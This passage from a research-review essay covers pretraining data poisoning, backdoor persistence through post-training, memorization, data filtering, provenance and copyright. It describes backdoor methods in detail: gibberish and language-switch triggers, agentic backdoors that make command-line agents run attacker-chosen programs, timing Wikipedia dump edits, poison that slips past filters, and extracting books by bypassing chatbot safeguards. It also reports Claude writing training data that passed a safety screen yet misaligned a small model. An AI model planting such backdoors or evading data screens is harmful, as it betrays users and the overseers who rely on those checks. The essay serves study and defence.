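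This is the removal that the 2024 jailbreaking experiment had seemed to show. But the examples taught the model to answer in English, which is the opposite of what the backdoor did. Ordinary post-training doesn't train against gibberish this directly, because developers have no reason to do so. That may explain why the denial-of-service attack survived SFT and DPO while the language switch did not, but no experiment has compared the two under the same post-training. Model size may also matter. Souly and colleagues note that SFT was also the most effective remedy in *Sleeper Agents*, particularly for smaller models.

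### Why larger training sets dilute memorization more than poison

The finding that a backdoor takes a near-constant number of poisoned documents seems to conflict with the results on memorization. Wei and colleagues found in *Hubble* that a model memorized less from the same number of copies when its training set was five times larger. If adding clean text weakens a model's memory of a repeated biography, it should also weaken a backdoor learned from repeated examples.

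Model size may be part of the answer. Souly and colleagues gave larger models more clean text, and larger models learn from fewer examples, so the two effects could cancel out. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the team also trained their two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the number of poisoned documents still mattered more than their percentage.

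A likelier reason is that the model has to learn different things in the two cases. To recite a biography, it must store many details about one person, and later text about other people keeps adjusting the same parameters. A denial-of-service backdoor is a single rule, that nonsense follows a certain phrase, and the model learns it from hundreds of documents. Clean text almost never contains the phrase, so little of it contradicts the rule. This explanation is an inference from the two sets of results, and it has limits, since clean training did gradually weaken the German backdoor.

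The tests also differ. Wei and colleagues measured how much text they could recover, which can fall gradually. Souly and colleagues mainly checked whether a backdoor had passed a threshold, so a backdoor can weaken considerably and still pass. Within a single training run, Bordt and Pawelczyk's model nearly forgot benchmark questions that appeared four times in its training data. Including those questions raised its score on them by only about one percentage point, compared with 19 points for questions that appeared 144 times.

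### From gibberish to commands

Gibberish is easy to plant and does limited damage. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a more dangerous attack on agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. They aimed to make such an agent download and run a program the attacker chose. Carlini, Rando and Yiming Zhang also worked on this paper, but again Ippolito did not.

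The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1% of them poisoned. They then put all the models through clean SFT and DPO, followed by reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, a stage the 2024 study didn't include. The triggers were either a rare string that the attacker would have to put in front of the agent or ordinary text that could already be on the victim's computer.

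After all three stages, the largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts with the ordinary trigger. On a single attempt, the rate was 50.9%. With the rare trigger, the rates were 10.5% and 1.8%. Poisoned models almost never produced the command without a trigger, and clean models never did.

Post-training hardly weakened the backdoor, and SFT made it much more effective. With the ordinary trigger, the largest model's success rate over 32 attempts rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after SFT, then stayed almost level through DPO and reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues think that a pretrained model does not yet know the conversation format in which the agent works, and that SFT, by teaching it that format, lets it act on what it learned from the poisoned text.

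The form of the poisoned text also made a large difference. When the team used imitation conversations, as in the 2024 study, the figure fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. A failed attack may therefore show only that the attacker chose a poor method, which is another reason not to treat the 2024 jailbreaking result as proof that such attacks are impossible.

Success rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%. The team expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but three sizes up to 4 billion parameters are weak evidence for that. Results also varied widely between training runs, from 24.4% to 83.5% across the three runs at the middle size. The reinforcement learning used only 200 tasks, very few by commercial standards.

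Hu and colleagues say that Souly and colleagues showed that poison survives SFT and DPO, but the earlier paper explicitly does not claim this. Hu and colleagues' data suggest that 250 documents would not be enough for every attack. When they cut the poisoning rate to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents, in a single run with the rare trigger, success over 32 attempts fell from 20.0% to 1.4%. Souly and colleagues had planted a reliable gibberish backdoor with slightly less text. The attack Hu and colleagues used was more complex, but the model still only had to reproduce a fixed command. They did not test whether an attacker could plant behaviour that adapts to each situation, such as writing subtle flaws into different programs.

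### Memorized text after post-training

Memorized text can also survive post-training. In the 2023 paper on extracting training data from ChatGPT, Ippolito and nine co-authors recovered memorized text from production models that had already been post-trained. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that further fine-tuning made post-trained models reproduce long passages of copyrighted books, and concluded that post-training hides memorization rather than removing it. Mireshghallah, who considers word-for-word leakage overrated as a privacy threat, has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

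Other research also describes post-training as fairly shallow. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) collects evidence that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples can undo it. If so, much of what a model learned in pretraining would remain after post-training.

But post-training isn't always so easy to undo. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) examines how text about AI in the pretraining data affects a model's later behaviour. The effects of that text persisted through post-training, as the poison had. When the researchers trained the finished models further on harmless multiple-choice questions and Python code, the models' behaviour did not return to what it had been before post-training.

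## What follows for the handling of training data, for privacy and for copyright?

Post-training does not reliably remove a backdoor or a memorized phone number, so developers have good reason to control what goes into the training data. Zhang and colleagues start from the premise that the internet is "fundamentally untrustworthy", because anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, write a Reddit post or put a billion tokens on a website. Their experiments measured what an attacker could do with 0.1% of a training set, but they also had to argue that an outsider could control that much.

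### How much of a training set could an outsider write?

Their estimate uses Wikipedia, which almost every developer includes. Developers can download it as a dump, a copy of the articles that Wikipedia makes on a regular schedule. Someone who changes an article just before Wikipedia makes the copy can get the change into the dump, even if an editor removes it from the live page minutes later. Carlini and eight co-authors, not including Ippolito, estimated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2024) that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, the model family in the poisoning experiments. The share of OLMo's data open to this attack is therefore

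0.065 × 0.043 ≈ 0.0028,

or about 0.28% of all tokens. (Zhang and colleagues give 0.27%.) This is almost three times the 0.1% in their main experiments, and 280 times the 0.001% at which the gibberish attack still persisted.

The figure shows how much an attacker could reach, which is more than anyone is likely to use. It assumes that the attacker takes every opportunity to edit and that the developer's filters let everything through. Editors would surely notice an attack on that scale, but a smaller one could be enough. To control 0.001% of OLMo's data, an attacker would need only about one Wikipedia token in 4,300. The estimate also leaves out every other website and copies of Wikipedia articles elsewhere in the training data.

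He, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, object that researchers often assume an attacker can reach the training data but don't show how. Meta, for instance, takes most of the pretraining text for its Llama models from the web, but removes unsafe material and low-quality pages. Developers also supervise the writing of post-training data. He, Xing and colleagues add that each later stage of training uses different data and has a different goal, so an attacker who reaches only one stage can't be sure the poison will survive the rest.

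The experiments on persistence rebut much of the argument that later training stages dilute poison. The main example of dilution in He and colleagues' paper is poison that an attacker adds during SFT and that preference training then weakens. But three of Zhang and colleagues' four pretraining attacks survived both SFT and preference training.

The argument about cleaning is harder to answer. Zhang and colleagues inserted their poison into a sample of a dataset that its makers had already cleaned, so the poison never went through a filter. The Wikipedia estimate has the same gap, since it shows that an outsider could write the text but not that the text would get through a company's filters. He and colleagues still list web crawling among the weak points that researchers should test with more realistic attacks.

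### What filters miss, and what they cost

Zhang and colleagues expect some of their attacks to get past most filters. A filter for offensive text might catch the jailbreaking examples, and one that looks for improbable text might catch the gibberish. But the belief manipulation examples are ordinary English. A sentence claiming that HP makes more reliable printers than Epson could come from a product review. The team inferred this from how filters work and did not test it. They also point out that filtering differs by source, and that OLMo's developers did not remove offensive text from Wikipedia articles.

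Stricter filtering can improve a model in one respect and worsen it in another. Ippolito was one of six core contributors to an earlier project on this, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023). The team trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, each on a different version of C4 or the Pile. For some versions, they used a classifier to score each document for insults, threats and obscenity, and removed everything above a threshold. The resulting models wrote less offensive text but did worse on a broad set of question-answering tasks. For other versions, they removed documents that a second classifier rated as low quality. These models did better on the tasks, despite having less training data, but wrote more offensive text.

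The most offensive documents scored higher for quality than the least offensive ones, so a quality filter can't be relied on to remove offensive pages. Longpre and colleagues conclude that no single filter suits every purpose. They also found that models did worse on test material from a different period than their training data. Fine-tuning did not close the gap, which makes this another case where the effect of a pretraining choice persists through later training.

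These filters look for offensive or badly written text, but poisoned text need not be either. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) give a stronger reason to doubt filters in *Phantom Transfer*. They had a model write short answers to everyday requests under a hidden instruction to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and then removed the answers that referred to the target. Other models still picked up the preference when fine-tuned on the rest. None of eleven defences reliably stopped this, even when a filtering model was told exactly how the attack worked or another model paraphrased every answer.

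The result may not carry over to pretraining. In most of the tests, every example in the fine-tuning data was poisoned, and success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. Souly and colleagues had found that the number mattered for their backdoors, not the percentage. A preference hidden this way might fade in trillions of tokens of other text.

Adding clean data does not always protect a model. Clarke and colleagues (November 2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that in small models, poisoned data that has little effect alone can create a backdoor when combined with clean, contrasting data. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, found that Claude, when asked and given enough attempts, could write training data that passed a safety screen and still made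 a small model misaligned.

### Planting harmless backdoors

Zhang and colleagues, including Ippolito, recommend that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs. A developer might add training documents in which a marmalade recipe always follows the phrase "teal bassoon 41". If the finished chatbot answers that phrase with the recipe, an attacker's backdoor of similar size and complexity could probably survive training too. By planting several backdoors at different poisoning rates, the developer could learn how much text an attacker would need. Zhang and colleagues credit the idea to two earlier publications, one of them Google's report on its PaLM 2 model.

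Such a test would help settle the dispute with He and colleagues, because it would use a company's real training process instead of a small imitation. If the developer added the documents before cleaning the data, the test would also cover the filters. He and colleagues also want researchers to use poisoning as a tool, for example by inserting chosen patterns to study memorization. But if a planted backdoor disappeared, that would be weak evidence of safety, since a real attacker might write the poison in a more effective form, as Hu and colleagues did.

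Researchers can also plant backdoors to test detection methods. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed a defender who can inspect the model's parameters and knows what harm to look for, but doesn't have the trigger or the training data. The most successful method tried about 24,000 tokens, one at a time, and ranked them by how often they set off the harmful behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases.

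Even this result overstates how well the method would work in practice, because the team had put the real trigger among the candidates. A defender looking for a phrase like "vellum otter 93" would have far more combinations to try. In some models, many random tokens also set off the behaviour, so a high score did not prove that anyone had planted a trigger. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

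### Where the text came from, and who agreed to its use

A developer who can't tell whether a text is safe by reading it can still check where it came from. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining records of data provenance with audits of the finished model, since such audits sometimes detected their attack. Provenance also includes the terms on which a developer may use a text, and Ippolito has worked on these too.

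*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), which lists Ippolito as an adviser, audited 14,000 web domains that supply text to C4 and two similar datasets. The team used archived pages to track changes in each site's terms of service and its robots.txt file, which lists the pages web crawlers may or may not visit. They counted a site's text as restricted if its robots.txt file barred at least one crawler run by a major AI company or web archive from the whole site.

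Between April 2023 and April 2024, the restricted share of the three datasets rose from about 1% of tokens to between 5% and 7%. On the largest and best-maintained sites, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. Terms of service restricted far more, about 45% of C4, and often conflicted with the same site's robots.txt file. On the most important sites in C4, restrictions on OpenAI's crawlers covered 25.9% of tokens, compared with 4.1% for Meta's. Longpre and colleagues blame these problems on a system that wasn't designed with AI in mind. The law does not enforce robots.txt, and most crawlers ignore terms of service.

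Better enforcement of robots.txt would not help everyone. The Nether Combe allotment society could shut every crawler out of its website, but the gardening sites that copied its notice, including Ottoline Pask's phone number, could still let crawlers in. A robots.txt file records the wishes of whoever runs the site, who may not have written the text or be the person it describes.

The restrictions may also change how exposed a training set is to poisoning. News sites, forums and social media accounted for most of the increase in restrictions, so crawlers that respect them will collect relatively more from shops and other organisations. Developers would lose both news articles that editors have checked and forum posts that anyone could have written. The audit doesn't show which loss matters more for security.

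### What the law makes of memorized text

In July 2023, computer scientists and lawyers met in Honolulu to discuss the legal problems of generative AI, mainly privacy and intellectual property. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents their conclusions. Ippolito is one of four equal lead authors, but the contributors do not necessarily endorse every claim, so the report is weak evidence of Ippolito's views.

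It recommends a shared glossary, a list of the legal issues and a joint research agenda. The glossary was needed because some lawyers at the meeting had thought "pre-training" meant preparing data before training starts. The two professions also understood privacy differently. Computer scientists often define it with a formula, while in law it depends on what people could reasonably expect in a particular setting. Pask agreed to let gardeners ring about a key, but that doesn't mean Pask would expect a chatbot to give the same number to a stranger who asks where Pask can be reached.

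Copyright does not protect the phone number, which is a fact, but it would protect a poem on the same page, even one that revealed nothing private. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue in *The Files are in the Computer* that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of that work under copyright law. If courts agreed, a company could be liable for distributing such a model even if nobody ever extracted the text.

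How much this matters depends on the book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from a pirated collection. Moving through each book ten characters at a time, they gave the model fifty tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next fifty exactly. They counted a passage as extractable if this was at least 0.1%. That sounds low, but a model reaches it only if the average probability of each token (the geometric mean) is at least

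0.001^(1/50) ≈ 0.87.

Most models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of passages across the collection, but nearly all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book. The researchers got it to write out almost the entire *Harry Potter* book, starting from the opening words "Mr. and Mrs. D". As a check, they tested Llama models on books published after the models' training and could extract only copyright notices and popular quotations.

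Cooper and colleagues think the results help both sides in court. Authors can argue that some models contain their books, and US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work. Developers can reply that models contain very little of most books, which makes it hard for all authors to sue as one group. A court could also find that a model contains a copy but that fair use, the US rule that permits some unlicensed copying, allows it. When the paper appeared, two US decisions had held that training can be fair use, and courts had been unreceptive to the claim that a model is a derivative work.

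Anyone can download those models, which had not been trained as chatbots. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes similar attempts, not all of them successful, on four commercial systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the opening of a book when asked, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

Lawyers now cite such research, sometimes for claims it cannot support. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, in which Liu and colleagues reported that fine-tuned chatbots could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. That figure counts matches as short as five words, whereas researchers usually require fifty tokens, or about 37 words. The prompts included detailed summaries of the passages, which could give away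 some of the wording, and the team did not compare the results with those for books the models had never seen. Cooper does accept the longest matches, some of them hundreds of words, as real extraction. The paper therefore supports the claim that post-training can hide memorized text, but not the estimate of how much.

Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, gives a similar warning about four papers, three of them written with Ippolito. Carlini looks for personal details rather than creative work, uses the most effective attack available and stops once the leak is clear. An early study found 600 memorized passages in GPT-2 after researchers checked only 1,800 candidates by hand, but people have cited the 600 as if they were all the model contained. Carlini thinks that, for copyright purposes, the papers establish only that models sometimes output their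 training data.

### Where privacy, copyright and safety meet

Privacy, copyright and safety need different evidence, but all three depend on knowing what is in the training data and what the model retains. For each document, a developer would want to know whom it describes, who owns it, who could have altered it, and whether the finished model can repeat it or behaves differently because of it. This is an inference from the research as a whole, though Ippolito's joint papers make parts of the connection. The workshop report discusses privacy and copyright together, and the poisoning paper briefly connects copyright with security.

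Pratyush Maini, another memorization researcher, argued in a July 2025 talk, *What Memorization Research Taught Me About Safety*, that methods for measuring memorization, detecting unauthorised use of data and testing whether a model has forgotten something give a deeper view of safety than filtering a model's output. He also related these methods to copyright and ownership, and called for models that are safe from the start, rather than harmful models covered with "patches of alignment".

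A remedy for one problem may do little for another. Removing repeated text reduces memorization, which helps with both privacy and copyright, but it would probably miss much of the gibberish poison, because Zhang and colleagues put a different random string in each document. A filter for exact copies can fail on both privacy and copyright. Copyright law also protects a work's expressive elements, which is one reason Wei and colleagues included paraphrases in their experiments. Leaving out books would avoid many copyright disputes, and in the Pile, books also contained the most personal information. But *A Pretrainer's Guide* found that books were among the most useful sources for a model's abilities.

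In the poisoning paper, Zhang and colleagues connect copyright with security by suggesting that publishers could use a denial-of-service backdoor against chatbots that look up web pages to write answers. If a model already had the backdoor, a publisher could put the trigger on its pages, and the chatbot would produce gibberish whenever it retrieved one. They did not test this. The tactic would not keep the publisher's articles out of the training data or stop a model from repeating ones it had already memorized. Somebody would also have to poison the model first, and anyone who found the trigger on a publisher's page could use it to disrupt the chatbot elsewhere.
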